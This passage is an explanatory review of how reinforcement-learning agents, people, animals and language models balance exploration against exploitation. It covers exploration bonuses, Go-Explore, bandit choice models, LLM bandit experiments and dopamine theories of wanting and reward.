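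Some of the progress in these years came from better learning algorithms. *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* (2019) added several bonuses to the same strong agent. Pseudo-counts reached 5,000 points in Montezuma's Revenge and matched the newer bonuses, although the comparison left out RND's changes to training. ε-greedy did poorly.

### Paying for what the agent learns

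Another answer to the noisy TV is to reward improvement in prediction. Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, define the bonus as

bonus = expected log error of the previous model − log error of the current model

For the random screen, both terms settle at the logarithm of 0.25, so the bonus falls to zero. A second network estimates the previous model's error. This is more reliable than running the old model again, because one lucky prediction from the old model could make the bonus negative even though the agent had learned something.

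Hou and colleagues tested this in MountainCar, a simple driving task, with an extra action that replaced the agent's observation with random numbers. Their learning-progress agent covered 77 percent of the possible situations without the noise and 67 percent with it. A version of curiosity that looks only at features the agent can influence fell from 91 percent to 13 percent. It is meant to ignore irrelevant noise, but here the agent could turn the noise on. Without the noise, however, four of the six rival methods explored more than the learning-progress agent.

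Information gain measures what the agent learns more directly. If θ stands for the unknown facts about how the world works, and H is the entropy of the agent's beliefs about them, then

information gain = H(θ before the observation) − H(θ after it)

Suppose a button opens one of two doors, and the agent thinks both equally likely. Pressing it once shows which one and gives ln 2, or about 0.69, units of information. Tossing a coin the agent already knows is fair gives no information about the coin. If the agent has no idea how biased a coin is, the first toss gives about 0.19 units on average, but after a hundred tosses the next one gives only about 0.005, because the agent has little left to learn about the coin.

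Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis (2025), in *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, prove that bonuses of this kind shrink to zero as the agent becomes certain about its environment. This matters because a bonus that lasts can permanently pull the agent away from the best policy for the task. Exact information gain is hard to compute because it requires a full probability distribution over possible worlds. A common approximation trains several prediction models and uses the disagreement between their predictions as the bonus. On the random screen, the models all learn to predict 0.5, so their predictions match and the bonus disappears.

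### Following one guess for a whole episode

Thompson sampling also extends to long tasks. The agent draws one complete guess about the world from its beliefs, works out the best policy for that guess and follows it until the episode ends. If it drew a new guess at every junction, it would keep changing its plan. Suppose every guess about the corridor includes a reward at the far end. The agent follows the best route under its guess until a turn fails, then rules out that turn and draws a new guess, so it needs at most 21 tries to reach the reward.

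For large neural networks, designers approximate those beliefs with an ensemble. Burda and colleagues describe a version by Ian Osband and colleagues in which each member adds a trainable network to a fixed random one. Where there is plenty of data, training cancels out the random part and the members give similar estimates. Elsewhere the random parts remain, so some members rate an unexplored region highly and others don't. The agent picks one member at random for each episode. If one in ten rates a distant room highly, the agent heads there in about one episode in ten, but if none does, it may never go. On Montezuma's Revenge, this approach did about as well as pseudo-counts.

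### Returning before exploring

Even with a good exploration bonus, an agent can fail to reach distant rewards. *First return, then explore* (2020) identifies two reasons. In "detachment", the agent forgets how to get back to a promising place, which can happen after the bonuses along the way have faded. In "derailment", the agent starts exploring before it gets back there, and its random moves take it off a route that requires precise actions.

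*Go-Explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2019) deals with both problems by keeping an archive of places the agent has reached. The agent picks a promising one, returns to it without exploring, then explores from there and adds any new places to the archive. In a simulator, it can return by loading a saved state. A final stage uses the successful routes as demonstrations to train a policy that copes with randomness.

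In the corridor, an agent that always restarts from the furthest junction it has reached needs two tries per junction on average, or 40 in total. Even if it picks evenly among the junctions in its archive, it needs about 420 tries, compared with a million for random play from the start.

Go-Explore averaged 43,791 points in Montezuma's Revenge without prior knowledge of the game, and over 650,000 when its designers supplied that knowledge. A later version beat human scores on every Atari game that earlier algorithms had failed to master.

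### Current results on games and interactive tests

GowU, another method that uses saved states, has the best results without game-specific knowledge on three of the hardest games. Mhammedi and Cohan designed it to run groups of simulated players, each of which makes short bursts of mostly repeated random moves. When a player dies, it restarts from the position of the surviving player with the most points, and RND's prediction error breaks ties in favour of unfamiliar places. GowU trains no policy while exploring. Afterwards, an agent learns from the best routes, starting near the end of each one and working backwards. In tests on Montezuma's Revenge, exploration failed without RND's prediction error.

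| Average score | Montezuma's Revenge | Pitfall! | Venture |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bonus (PPO, a standard algorithm) | 2,497 | 0 | 0 |
| RND | 8,152 | −3 | 1,859 |
| Go-Explore, no game knowledge | 43,791 | 6,945 | 2,281 |
| GowU, after training on its routes | 196,312 | 101,972 | 6,436 |
| Average human | 4,753 | 6,464 | 1,188 |

These scores depend on restoring earlier states during training, which a robot usually can't do. Lintunen and Machado tested agents that learn from one continuous stream of play, with no saved states. Their agent, Wayfarer, discovers "options", which are skills that last for many steps. It looks for features of the game that change slowly, such as which part of the map the player is in. For each feature, it learns one skill that increases it and another that decreases it. In Private Eye, it learned a skill that reaches the item about 600 single decisions away.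 A handful of skills can replace the 70 decisions needed to reach the first key in Montezuma's Revenge, so an agent choosing skills at random has a realistic chance of reaching it.

Wayfarer has the best overall results of any single-stream agent on a set of ten hard Atari games, with a median score of 0.69, where 1 is human performance. But neither Wayfarer nor the agents it was compared with earned a positive score in Pitfall!, where GowU averages over 100,000. Exploration in these games is now largely solved for agents that can return to saved states, but it is still hard for agents that can't.

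In newer tests, an agent must explore a game it has never seen, without millions of practice runs. ARC-AGI-3, which Chollet (2026) introduced in March 2026, consists of turn-based games with no instructions or stated goals. Humans can solve all of them, but the best AI systems scored 0.26 percent at launch, according to ARC Prize (2026), the organisation behind the test.

That gap closed within the year. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 went from solving at most the first level of one game to solving all six when it kept its earlier reasoning and condensed long histories instead of losing them. Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) reported that by December GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 100 percent with a special test setup, and the winner of the separate open competition had reached 72.56 percent. The gain from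 better memory makes sense because an agent that forgets what it has tried has to explore the same things again.

### People and the pull of novelty

In *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments*, Modirshanechi, Lin and colleagues (2025) built a version of the noisy TV for people. Participants moved through a network of 61 images by clicking one of three disks under each image. Six images formed a path to the goals and two were traps. From one point on the path, participants could also enter a region of 50 images, where most clicks led to another image at random. One disk, always the same, led back out.

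Participants had to reach a goal five times. They knew there were three goals, worth 2, 3 and 4 Swiss francs, but the experimenters had made two of them practically unreachable, so everyone kept finding the same one. The experimenters had assigned its value at random. The analysis covers 57 people.

Participants whose goal paid 2 francs had a good reason to keep looking. They searched longer than the others and spent more time in the random region. They searched as long in the last round as in the second, though the region never led to anything better. Some people whose goal paid 4 francs also kept going back there, though they had already found the best reward. Poor memory doesn't explain this well. When participants drew a map afterwards, at least 75 percent got each link on the main path right, and 30 of the 57 drew the whole path correctly.

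Modirshanechi and colleagues compared models in which people seek novelty, surprise or information gain, or have no such drive, and the novelty-seeking model fitted best. An agent seeking information gain has less incentive to explore the region once it has learned that the region is random, but with 50 images, each one stays fairly rare and therefore fairly novel. The model treats novelty as a reward in itself, as some theories of dopamine do, and weighs it against money. The weight given to novelty depends on optimism, the expectation of finding a better goal than the one already found.

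The experimenters assigned the values at random, so the differences between groups are good evidence that the value of the known goal changes how much people explore. These differences are weaker evidence for optimism in particular, because a 2-franc goal is also less attractive to return to. The model has about 30 parameters and allows the weights to differ between groups from the start. Its creators describe it as a summary of behaviour that may not match how people actually think. Extra clicks also cost participants no money, though they took time.

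### When a bonus changes nothing

A novelty bonus can also add little. In *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory*, Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen (2026) tested two bonuses on agents with several kinds of memory. In one task, the agent sees ten symbols in a fixed order and must repeat them backwards. Its actions don't change what it sees, so it can't seek out anything new. Neither bonus changed any agent's success rate by more than 8 percentage points. Agents with suitable memory succeeded about 90 percent of the time with or without a bonus, and some of the others never succeeded.

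A more general result holds under two conditions. The reward must depend on everything the agent needs to remember, and the immediate reward must rank the available actions well enough that information about the future would not improve the choice. An agent that remembers what it needs and always takes the action with the highest immediate reward then follows the best possible policy, so a bonus cannot improve it. The proof shows that this policy is best, but doesn't guarantee that training will find it.

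Frequent rewards don't always help an agent succeed. In one task, the agent has to find an invisible path by trial and error, and a wrong step sends it back to the start. With a reward only at the end, one type of agent succeeded 16 percent of the time. Adding E3B, a bonus for observations unlike earlier ones in the same episode, raised that to 56 percent. When the designers rewarded the agent for each step forward along the path, it succeeded 75 percent of the time without E3B and 61 percent with it. When they instead rewarded it for re-entering familiar squares, it succeeded 7 percent of the time without E3B and 55 percent with it.

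A bonus can do harm because it changes what the agent is trying to maximise. However, if Φ(s) is any fixed score for each state, adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for every move from s to s′ leaves the best policy unchanged, because the terms cancel and the total depends only on where the agent starts and ends. Ordinary novelty bonuses don't have this form, so they can change the best policy.

### Telling a weak bonus from one that has replaced the task

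A designer should record task reward, bonus and the number of different states visited separately, because total reward can rise while the agent makes no progress on the task. If the bonus is too weak, the agent stops reaching new states while much of the environment is still unexplored, and it earns little or no task reward. This can happen even when the agent's actions look random. When Malegaonkar and colleagues added a small penalty for stepping off the invisible path, every agent's success rate fell to zero without a bonus. The agents still chose very randomly, but only among moves they had learned were safe, until time ran out.

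An agent that pursues the bonus instead of the task keeps collecting a lot of it without finding much that is new, as in the example of the two rooms. It may also avoid finishing the task. Suppose reaching the goal gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, while wandering gives a bonus of 0.03 per step that never fades. With a discount factor of 0.99, wandering forever has a discounted return of 0.03 / (1 − 0.99) = 3, so the agent does better by never reaching the goal.

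To set the bonus's weight, designers can copy the agent partway through training and continue with different weights. If a higher weight leads to new states and then to more task reward, the bonus was too weak. If the task score rises soon after the designer switches the bonus off, the agent could already do the task and the bonus was keeping it from doing so. Comparing the size of the bonus with the task reward is less informative and isn't enough to set the weight. On the invisible path, one bonus averaged 2.6 times the penalty and another only 0.3 times, yet both got the best agents exploring again. Designers can also set a minimum amount of exploration and let the weight adjust automatically, but an agent watching a noisy TV can meet that minimum too unless the measure of exploration ignores pure noise.

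## Measuring the balance from a learner's choices

A designer can look up an artificial agent's ε or τ in its code, but researchers studying an animal, a person or a language model have to infer the balance from the learner's choices. A switch between options can have several causes, so counting switches isn't enough. Someone who leaves slot machine A for machine B may be choosing at random, checking an option they know little about, or exploiting, because A has just paid badly and B now looks better. To tell these causes apart, researchers pick a task in which they would lead to different choices, then fit a mathematical model to the choices the learner makes.

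### Three standard tasks

In the restless four-armed bandit, the average payouts of four machines drift during the game. In *Dopaminergic modulation of the exploration/exploitation trade-off in human decision-making* (Chakroun, Mathar and colleagues, 2020), 31 men played 300 rounds in each of three sessions. Each machine's average moved by about 2.8 points per round, with a slight pull back towards 50, and individual payouts varied randomly around that average by about 4 points. Participants therefore gradually lost track of the average of any machine they stopped playing. By the fifth round they picked the best machine about half the time, and over the rest of the task they picked it 68 percent of the time.

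In this task, participants' choices determine what they know about each machine. They mostly pick machines that pay well, so the machine with the highest value is usually also the one they know best. This makes it hard to tell whether they are seeking reward or avoiding uncertainty.

The horizon task avoids this by fixing the first four picks of each game. The participant sees either two payouts from each of two machines, or one from one machine and three from the other, and then makes one or six free choices. Researchers analyse only the first free choice, because after that the participant again controls which machine they learn about. The measure of directed exploration described earlier compares long games with short ones, so any dislike of uncertain options that is the same in both cancels out.

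The third task is a grid of correlated rewards. A common version has 121 tiles in a square and allows 20 or 40 clicks, so players can't try every tile. Neighbouring tiles give similar rewards, and a good player uses each result to guess the rewards nearby. Choosing an untried tile can therefore be exploitation, since a tile next to one that gave 80 may be the safest choice. The researcher has to estimate how far each player generalises from one tile to the next, or cautious exploitation will look like exploration.

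### The choice model

The usual model extends the softmax rule:

P(option) ∝ exp((value + φ × uncertainty + ρ × repetition) / τ)

where repetition is 1 for the option the learner chose last time and 0 for the others. The uncertainty bonus φ is the amount of reward that one unit of uncertainty is worth to the learner, and a negative φ means the learner avoids uncertain options. The repetition bonus ρ is what the learner would give up to make the same choice again. The temperature τ sets how much randomness remains once the model has taken the other terms into account.

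For one of Chakroun and colleagues' participants, φ was 1.34, ρ was 4.11 points and τ was about 3.4 points. To use these numbers, the researcher also needs a learning rule that supplies the values and uncertainties. The best-fitting rule was a Kalman filter, which keeps an estimate m and an uncertainty σ (a standard deviation) for each machine and updates the chosen one after each payout r:

m ← m + κ × (r − m), with κ = σ² / (σ² + 16)

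The 16 is the variance of the payout noise. If the learner picks the same machine every round, that machine's σ settles at about 3.9 points and its κ at about 0.49. If the learner then doesn't pick it for ten rounds, σ grows to about 8.9 and κ to 0.83, so the learner gives its next payout much more weight.

Suppose this participant has just picked machine A, which has a value of 60 and an uncertainty of 3.9. Machine B has a value of 57, and its uncertainty has risen to 8.9 because the participant hasn't picked it for ten rounds. If we ignore the other two machines, A scores 60 + 5.2 + 4.1 = 69.3 and B scores 57 + 11.9 = 68.9, so the chance of picking A again is about 53 percent. If φ and ρ were both zero, it would be about 70 percent.

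Fitting the model means running this calculation for every round and searching for the parameters that make the learner's actual choices most probable. Chakroun and colleagues compared eight versions by how well each predicted sessions left out of the fit. The version with a Kalman filter, φ and ρ did best. It gave the participants' actual choices a typical probability of 55 percent, compared with 25 percent for guessing among the four machines. Adding a term that made choices more random when total uncertainty was high didn't improve the predictions.

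### How a habit can pass for exploitation

People often repeat a choice just because they made it last time. If the model has no ρ, this repetition has to be fitted with the other parameters. The fitted τ may be lower, which makes the learner look like a firm exploiter. The fitted φ may also be lower, because the machine someone has just picked is usually the one they are least uncertain about, so a preference for repeating looks like a dislike of uncertainty.

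Leaving out ρ can greatly distort the estimate of φ. In the example, a model with the same τ but no ρ would need a φ of only about 0.52 to produce the 53 percent, although the participant's φ is 1.34. A researcher would conclude that this person had little interest in uncertain options, when they are quite willing to explore but have a habit that counteracts it. Chakroun and colleagues found that including ρ improved the fit and made φ easier to interpret.

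The two explanations predict different choices when a poor payout makes another machine look better. An exploiter switches to that machine, while a learner acting out of habit stays. A task needs enough of these moments for the fit to separate ρ from the other parameters. The formula also includes only the previous round, so it can miss a habit that builds up over many.

### Learning rate, temperature and parameter recovery

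A simpler learning rule replaces κ with a fixed learning rate α. This creates another ambiguity, because a slow learner with consistent choices can behave much like a fast learner with noisy ones. Suppose both learners start with values of zero for two options. One option gives a reward of 1 on each of its first three tries, and the learners have no results from the other. The table shows how likely each learner is to choose the rewarded option next.

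| Rewards so far | α = 0.1, τ = 0.1 | α = 0.5, τ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 73% |
| 2 | 87% | 82% |
| 3 | 94% | 85% |

After one reward, the value is α and the choice depends only on α/τ, so the two learners have the same choice probabilities. These later differ, but distinguishing a choice probability of 87 percent from one of 82 percent takes a few hundred choices of the same kind. Changing the payouts makes the learners easier to tell apart, because the fast learner abandons a failing option within a few rounds while the slow one keeps going back to it.

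Parameter recovery checks whether a given experiment can tell such learners apart. The researcher simulates learners with a range of values for α, τ, φ and ρ, using the same task and number of rounds as the experiment, then fits the model to their choices. If the estimates match the true values, the design is good enough to measure these parameters. If the fit repeatedly gives a low α and a low τ for learners simulated with a high α, the experiment can't support claims about either parameter, however precise the estimates look. The researcher can check the model comparison similarly, by simulating data from each version of the model and seeing whether the comparison identifies the version that generated the data.

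To test whether real learners follow the model, researchers simulate choices from the fitted model and look for patterns in the real data that are missing from the simulation. Good recovery doesn't show that real learners follow the model, because the simulated learners followed it by design.

### Language models as participants

A language model can play a bandit game by reading a prompt that lists earlier choices and results, then naming its next choice. Its weights stay fixed, so anything it learns comes from the conversation. In 2024, Akshay Krishnamurthy and colleagues tested whether models explore well under these conditions. *DORA Explorer* (Gurjar, Ishmam and Marino, 2026) reports that only one of the 2024 study's 32 prompt designs worked reliably. That design used GPT-4, asked it to reason step by step and gave it a summary of the results so far.

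Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026), in *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads*, had DeepSeek, GPT-4.1 and Gemini-2.5 play a game in which they repeatedly chose between two planets, X and Y, that sometimes yielded gold. They simulated 200 runs of 100 rounds for each condition and limited the models to one-letter answers, which left no room for reasoning. When both planets yielded gold 25 percent of the time, the models almost always started with X. At a sampling temperature of 0, at least four in five choices went to the same planet in 90 to 97 percent of runs, depending on the model. People in an earlier experiment had split their choices about evenly.

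A learner loses nothing by sticking to one planet when both are equally rewarding. This also worked well for the models when X gave a reward 75 percent of the time and Y 25 percent. At a temperature of 0, GPT-4.1 and Gemini-2.5 collected 73 and 74 rewards, close to the 75 available on average. But the models also tended to try the better planet first, so this result is little evidence of whether they would have found it in the other position.

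Sampling temperature controls how randomly a language model chooses each word, whereas the τ of the choice model describes the resulting behaviour. Wang and colleagues raised the sampling temperature as far as 2.0, and the models mostly stayed rigid. Some rigidity is expected, because a model that gives the letter X a probability of 99.9 percent at a temperature of 1 still gives it about 97 percent at 2. The exception was Gemini-2.5, which at 2.0 switched after half of its losses and a third of its wins, and collected only 50 rewards when X was better. Wang and colleagues attribute the low total to invalid answers, but these made up only about 2 percent, so most of the drop must come from the switching.

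Wang and colleagues attribute the rigidity to slow learning and a very low τ. Their fit didn't allow τ below 0.2, and nearly every estimate ended up at that limit. Slow learning and a low τ probably don't explain all of the rigidity. If a find counts as 1 and a miss as 0, a planet that pays a quarter of the time has a value of about 0.25, and at a τ of 0.2 a learner would still leave it for an untried planet in about 22 percent of rounds. At a sampling temperature of 0, the models switched after only 3 to 9 percent of losses. The fit had no ρ, so a habit of repeating, or a preference for the letter X, may account for the rest. Wang and colleagues suggest adding a repetition term to find out.

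### Settling early on one partner

*Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (Choi, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-4 and GPT-5 on a more practical version of the problem. The agent passed arithmetic questions to one of two partners, who answered correctly 60 and 50 percent of the time. Every round, the prompt listed each partner's record and included a reminder that a partner with few attempts might be underexplored. Over 30 runs of 50 rounds, all three models tended to settle on one partner within the first few rounds, often the worse one, and stay with it. GPT-5 explored somewhat more than the others. When the partners were right 50 and 10 percent of the time, Qwen sometimes gave nearly all its questions to the worse one.

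Picking the wrong partner in the 60–50 game is only weak evidence against an agent, because by the Lai–Robbins formula it would need to try the worse partner about 190 times, nearly four times the length of the game. The more serious fault is that the agents stopped checking when they had so little evidence. In the same game, UCB1 kept trying both partners and leaned towards the better one.

### Newer models

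Results for more recent models are more mixed. *Semantic Bandits* (Austin, Suleman and Cheung, 2026) tested Qwen3-32B, OLMo-3.1-32B and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite on three options, scoring regret from 0, for always choosing the best option, to 1, for always choosing the worst. When the options had meaningless names such as "f4tjo5" and each always paid the same amount, Qwen3 scored 0.15 to 0.16 and Gemini 0.15, about the same as UCB1. OLMo did worse, at 0.29 to 0.47. Trying each option once is enough to solve this version, so the scores show that Qwen3 and Gemini will do that, which is much easier than judging noisy results.

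The options' names could mislead the models. When the worst option was called "Highest" and the best "Lowest", Qwen3's regret rose to between 0.71 and 0.90. In a task about recommending clothes, OLMo's regret was 1.00, meaning it chose the worst option every time. The names had less effect on Gemini, whose regret was 0.17 to 0.27. Negative payouts made the models explore more, perhaps because a loss looks bad whatever the alternatives are. None of the three parameters in the choice model captures a preference that exists before the first result. A researcher fitting it to a language model should therefore let the starting values differ between options, or shuffle the names and positions.

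*Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (Guiomar, Torre and colleagues, 2026) separated gathering evidence from using it. In the task, one of four buttons shows red 90 percent of the time and the others 50 percent. The player presses buttons for 2 to 15 rounds, then names the one that favors red. Some buttons are unavailable at times, and only the final answer counts. People and the best language models were right about 61 percent of the time, while a perfect player would reach 68 percent.

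When the models reasoned at length before each choice, their losses from poor conclusions fell by an average of 10.9 percentage points, but their losses from poor button choices fell by an average of only 3.0. With this reasoning, several models drew conclusions at least as well as people. Every model still gathered evidence less well than people, and the difference was statistically significant for all but one.

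These experiments used models that are no longer the strongest, and none included GPT-6.2 Astra, for example. The results are better evidence of where exploration tends to go wrong than of what the best current agents can't do.

### Remedies that need no training

Developers can improve a model's exploration with or without further training. Choi and colleagues tried several fixes without training Qwen2.5-7B further. The model chose between two partners, one right 60 percent of the time and the other 40 percent. They counted a run as locked in on the worse partner if the agent chose that partner in most of the last ten rounds. This happened in 50 percent of runs with the ordinary prompt, 23.3 percent with the UCB formula in the prompt, and none when they supplied the calculated scores. Regret fell from 20.0 to 13.5 and then to 9.9, compared with 9.8 when UCB1 alone made the choices. If these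 games also lasted 50 rounds, the gap between the partners could have reduced the number of correct answers by at most 10, so the regret figures are best used only to compare the versions with each other.

Qwen could evidently follow an exploration rule but couldn't reliably do the arithmetic. When the scores are supplied, it only has to pick the larger number, so the exploration comes from the calculator rather than from Qwen. This method takes little computation and works well when there are few options and the results are easy to count.

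Choi and colleagues also built a version of UCB for groups of models that consult one another. It scores each possible partner by features such as past accuracy and how much its answer differs from the agent's own. In a group of four models of very different ability, average accuracy on difficult science questions was 57.6 percent with this method and 46.0 percent when the models chose their own partners. The gap was smaller in a stronger and more evenly matched group, at 76.5 versus 72.2 percent, since the choice of partner matters less when all the partners are good.

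When actions are whole sentences, there may be no repeated choices to count. Gurjar and colleagues' method, DORA, has the model list up to 20 different actions, scores each by how probable and how consistent its wording is, and picks among them with a softmax whose randomness can be adjusted. In a game with five buttons and 500 rounds, Llama-3.1 8B had a regret of 90.0 at a sampling temperature of 0 and 34.6 at 1.5. DORA lowered it to 28.7, while UCB reached 17.6. Raising the temperature alone therefore gave most of DORA's improvement over a temperature of 0, at least with one-word answers. In the text adventure TextWorld, raising the temperature to 1.5 cut the same model's score from 39 to 0 because many of its commands no longer made sense. DORA scored 45.

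### Is sampling curiosity?

Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, doubt that more varied output counts as curiosity. They argue that today's language-model agents explore "stochastically". A higher temperature, more attempts or a search over several lines of reasoning changes how an agent samples from a fixed model, but doesn't improve any prediction about the world. They propose four conditions for a curious agent and a fifth for one that works without being given a question. They also suggest tests for the first four that don't require looking inside the system.

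| Condition | Test |
|---|---|
| C1. Predict how the environment responds to actions | Compare predictions made before acting with the results |
| C2. Improve those predictions during the current task | Check that errors fall more than in an agent denied the same observations |
| C3. Choose actions for what they will teach | Offer actions of similar value and see whether the agent prefers the more informative one, and stops when its drive to learn is switched off |
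| C4. Keep the improvement after the conversation is gone | Clear the conversation but keep any stored memory, then clear both |
| C5. Choose what to investigate | None proposed |

An agent investigating a new material is only sampling if it generates many varied hypotheses and tests them in any order. To meet the first four conditions, it would have to predict the result of each possible experiment under competing hypotheses, run the experiment that best separates them, revise its beliefs, and carry the revised beliefs into later work. Amayuelas and colleagues cite WorldLLM as a system that does this without changing the language model's weights. It keeps a written list of hypotheses about its environment and chooses actions where its predictions have been wrong.

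The conditions concern how a system is organised, and a very simple system can come close to meeting them. UCB1 predicts payouts, updates its predictions, favours options it has little data on and keeps its counts. By this standard, Qwen with a UCB calculator is closer to curiosity than a much more capable model at a high temperature.

The main reply is that language models do learn within a conversation. As results accumulate in the prompt, the model's predictions can become more accurate, and some researchers describe this as a form of Bayesian inference. Amayuelas and colleagues accept that this learning may satisfy C1 and C2. But they argue that it doesn't by itself make an agent choose actions in order to learn from them, and that the improvement disappears once the observations exceed what the model can read at once.

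The objection about C4 depends on what counts as the agent. A language model alone loses what it learned, but one that saves notes to a file may not. The reset test would show whether the notes preserve its better predictions. C3 is harder to settle. Amayuelas and colleagues say that when the relevant computation may be hidden inside a model, we should conclude that nobody has demonstrated curiosity. This is weaker than their claim that current agents lack it.

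The button experiment gives a little evidence on C3. Without long reasoning, GPT-5 pressed buttons almost regardless of what it had seen. Its presses followed the evidence much more closely when it reasoned at length. But the most useful button to press in that game is also the one that already looks most likely to be the answer, so an agent that just returns to its favourite would make the same choices. The horizon task would distinguish exploring to learn from returning to a favourite, because an agent that explores to learn should pick the lesser-known option more often when six choices remain than when one does.

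## Theories that link dopamine to wanting and exploring

A choice model can describe how much an animal or a person explores, but it doesn't identify what in the brain sets that amount. Much of the research on this concerns dopamine, a chemical that cells in the midbrain release into other regions, especially the striatum, which helps select actions. Phasic dopamine comes in bursts and dips that last a fraction of a second, while tonic dopamine is the slowly changing background level. Theorists have proposed that one or the other corresponds to the error that trains an agent's values, to the temperature τ, or to the bonus for unfamiliar options. Several of these proposals could be true together, but some conflict.

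### Phasic dopamine as a prediction error

The best-known theory is that phasic dopamine signals prediction error, the difference between the reward received, or newly expected, and the reward predicted. Kakade and Dayan, in *Dopamine*, write it as

δ(t) = r(t) + v(t + 1) − v(t)

where r(t) is the reward at moment t and v(t) is the total reward the animal expects from then until the end of the trial. This is the temporal-difference formula, which many artificial agents also use, usually with v(t + 1) multiplied by the discount factor γ. A positive error raises v(t) and makes the action that led to it more likely.

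In the classic recordings, monkeys heard a sound, pressed a lever and got juice. Suppose the juice is worth 2 units. Before a monkey has learned what the sound means, v is zero throughout, so the error of 2 comes with the juice, which is when the cells fired. After learning, the sound raises v from 0 to 2, so the error comes with the sound instead. The juice then causes no error, because 2 + 0 − 2 = 0. If the juice doesn't arrive, the error is 0 + 0 − 2 = −2. When no juice came, the cells' firing dropped below its normal rate at the moment the juice was due.

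Some recordings seem to contradict the theory. Monkeys sat in front of two boxes, one that always held food and one that never did, and the cells fired briefly even when the empty box opened. Kakade and Dayan propose that for an instant the monkey can't tell which box is opening. If both are equally likely, v first rises to 1 and then moves to 2 or 0. The full box therefore produces two errors of +1, and the empty box produces an error of +1 followed by one of −1, which matches the short burst and dip in the recordings.

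In this theory, dopamine affects exploration only through what the animal learns. An animal with accurate value estimates would still need something else to determine how often it tries an option that looks worse.

### Incentive salience

Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson argue that dopamine sets how strongly a cue attracts an animal at a given moment. They call this attraction incentive salience, or "wanting". It can vary independently of "liking", the pleasure of the reward, and of what the animal has learned. For example, a person with an addiction may feel a strong pull towards a drug while expecting little pleasure from it.

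Zhang, Berridge and colleagues (2009), in *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*, express the idea as

pull of a cue = κ × r + γ × V

where r is the reward that directly follows the cue, V is the learned value of what comes later, and κ depends on the current state of the body and brain. Hunger raises κ for food cues and a full stomach lowers it. With κ at 1, the formula gives the ordinary learned value. For cases in which something unpleasant becomes attractive, they replace κ × r with r + log κ. If r is −1.3 and κ rises to 5, the result is about +0.3, although the animal has learned nothing new.

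They tested this with salt. Rats learned that one tone came before sugar and another came before an unpleasant solution three times as salty as seawater. The experimenters then used drugs to deplete the rats' sodium overnight, a state the rats had never been in, and played the tones without giving any salt or sugar. Cells in the ventral pallidum, which receives signals from the striatum, had previously fired strongly only to the sugar tone, but now fired at least as strongly to the salt tone.

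A learner that only stores values would have needed to taste salt again before its response changed. A learner that plans could in principle work out that salt had become useful, but Zhang and colleagues point out that the rats had no experience of salt in this state on which to base a plan. The experimenters changed the rats' appetite and recorded from the ventral pallidum, so the results don't show that dopamine carries κ.

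Another experiment tested dopamine more directly, using rats that had learned that a first cue led to a second cue and then to sugar. Amphetamine, which raises dopamine, increased neural firing mainly in response to the second cue. The formula predicts this because r is zero for the first cue, so multiplying it by κ has no effect. If the firing signaled only prediction error, it should have been strongest at the first cue, and the drug should not have changed learned values until the rats tasted the sugar again.

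### Sign-trackers and goal-trackers

The two theories also make different predictions about animals that learn the same thing but act differently. In the standard test, a lever slides into a rat's cage for a few seconds, and then food drops into a dish whatever the rat does. Some rats, called sign-trackers, approach the lever and sniff or gnaw it, while others, called goal-trackers, go to the dish. Both groups learn equally well that the lever predicts food. If phasic dopamine is simply a prediction error, its bursts should move from the food to the lever in both groups. If dopamine makes the lever attractive, only sign-trackers should have a burst when the lever appears.

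The results favour incentive salience. According to Heck, Quertemont and Anselme (2026), in *Motivation, attention, and uncertainty*, trained sign-trackers have a large dopamine burst when the lever appears, while goal-trackers have little or none then and still have one when the food arrives. *Quantifying Individual Variation in the Propensity to Attribute Incentive Salience* reports that dopamine blockers stop rats from learning or showing sign-tracking, but not goal-tracking. *A potential role for the paraventricular nucleus of the thalamus* traces this need for dopamine to the core of the nucleus accumbens, a part of the striatum.

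This is strong evidence that reward learning doesn't always depend on a dopamine prediction error. But dopamine may still signal prediction errors in sign-trackers. Gillis and Morrison (2019), in *Sign Tracking and Goal Tracking Are Characterized by Distinct Patterns*, found that accumbens cells responded less to the food as training went on only in sign-trackers, and a prediction error would shrink in the same way. Heck and colleagues describe models that combine the two theories. In these models, sign-trackers mainly use dopamine prediction errors to attach value to the lever itself, while goal-trackers learn which event follows which and plan from that.

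Sign-tracking also raises a problem for incentive salience. The theory predicts that a cue's attraction should change as soon as the reward becomes more or less attractive, but *Sign Tracking, but Not Goal Tracking, is Resistant to Outcome Devaluation* found that sign-trackers were slow to stop responding to a cue after its reward had lost its appeal. *Impacts of inter-trial interval duration on a computational model of sign-tracking* notes that other researchers dispute this difference between sign-trackers and goal-trackers. *Differential involvement of dopamine receptor subtypes in the acquisition of Pavlovian sign-tracking* adds that an animal that goes to the dish may still be attracted to the lever, since the type of cue and the taste of the food also affect where it goes.

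Heck and colleagues link wanting to exploration through uncertainty. They interpret rats' stronger response to a lever that only sometimes leads to food as a bias towards exploring and gathering information. However, gnawing the lever doesn't tell a rat whether food is coming, and the attraction to the lever can last after the uncertainty has gone. This attraction may therefore have evolved to support exploration without being a good way to explore in this test.

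### Tonic dopamine and the pace of work

Niv (2007), in *Cost, Benefit, Tonic, Phasic*, matches tonic dopamine to the net reward rate, which is the average reward per second minus the cost of effort. This rate is the price of time, because acting slowly delays every later reward. Acting quickly takes more effort. Suppose a lever press that lasts ℓ seconds costs 4/ℓ units of effort and the net reward rate is R. The total cost of the press is then

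4/ℓ + R × ℓ

which is lowest when ℓ = √(4/R). If R is 1 unit per second, the rat should take 2 seconds over each press. If R is 4, it should take 1 second.

The link between this rate and dopamine has a mathematical basis. When prediction errors are summed over a long period, all the v terms except the first and last cancel, leaving roughly the total reward. A slow average of phasic dopamine would therefore track the reward rate. The theory explains why raising dopamine makes animals respond faster in general and lowering it makes them sluggish. It also explains why hungry rats work harder even for water, because hunger makes the food they expect more valuable, so they lose more by being slow at anything they do.

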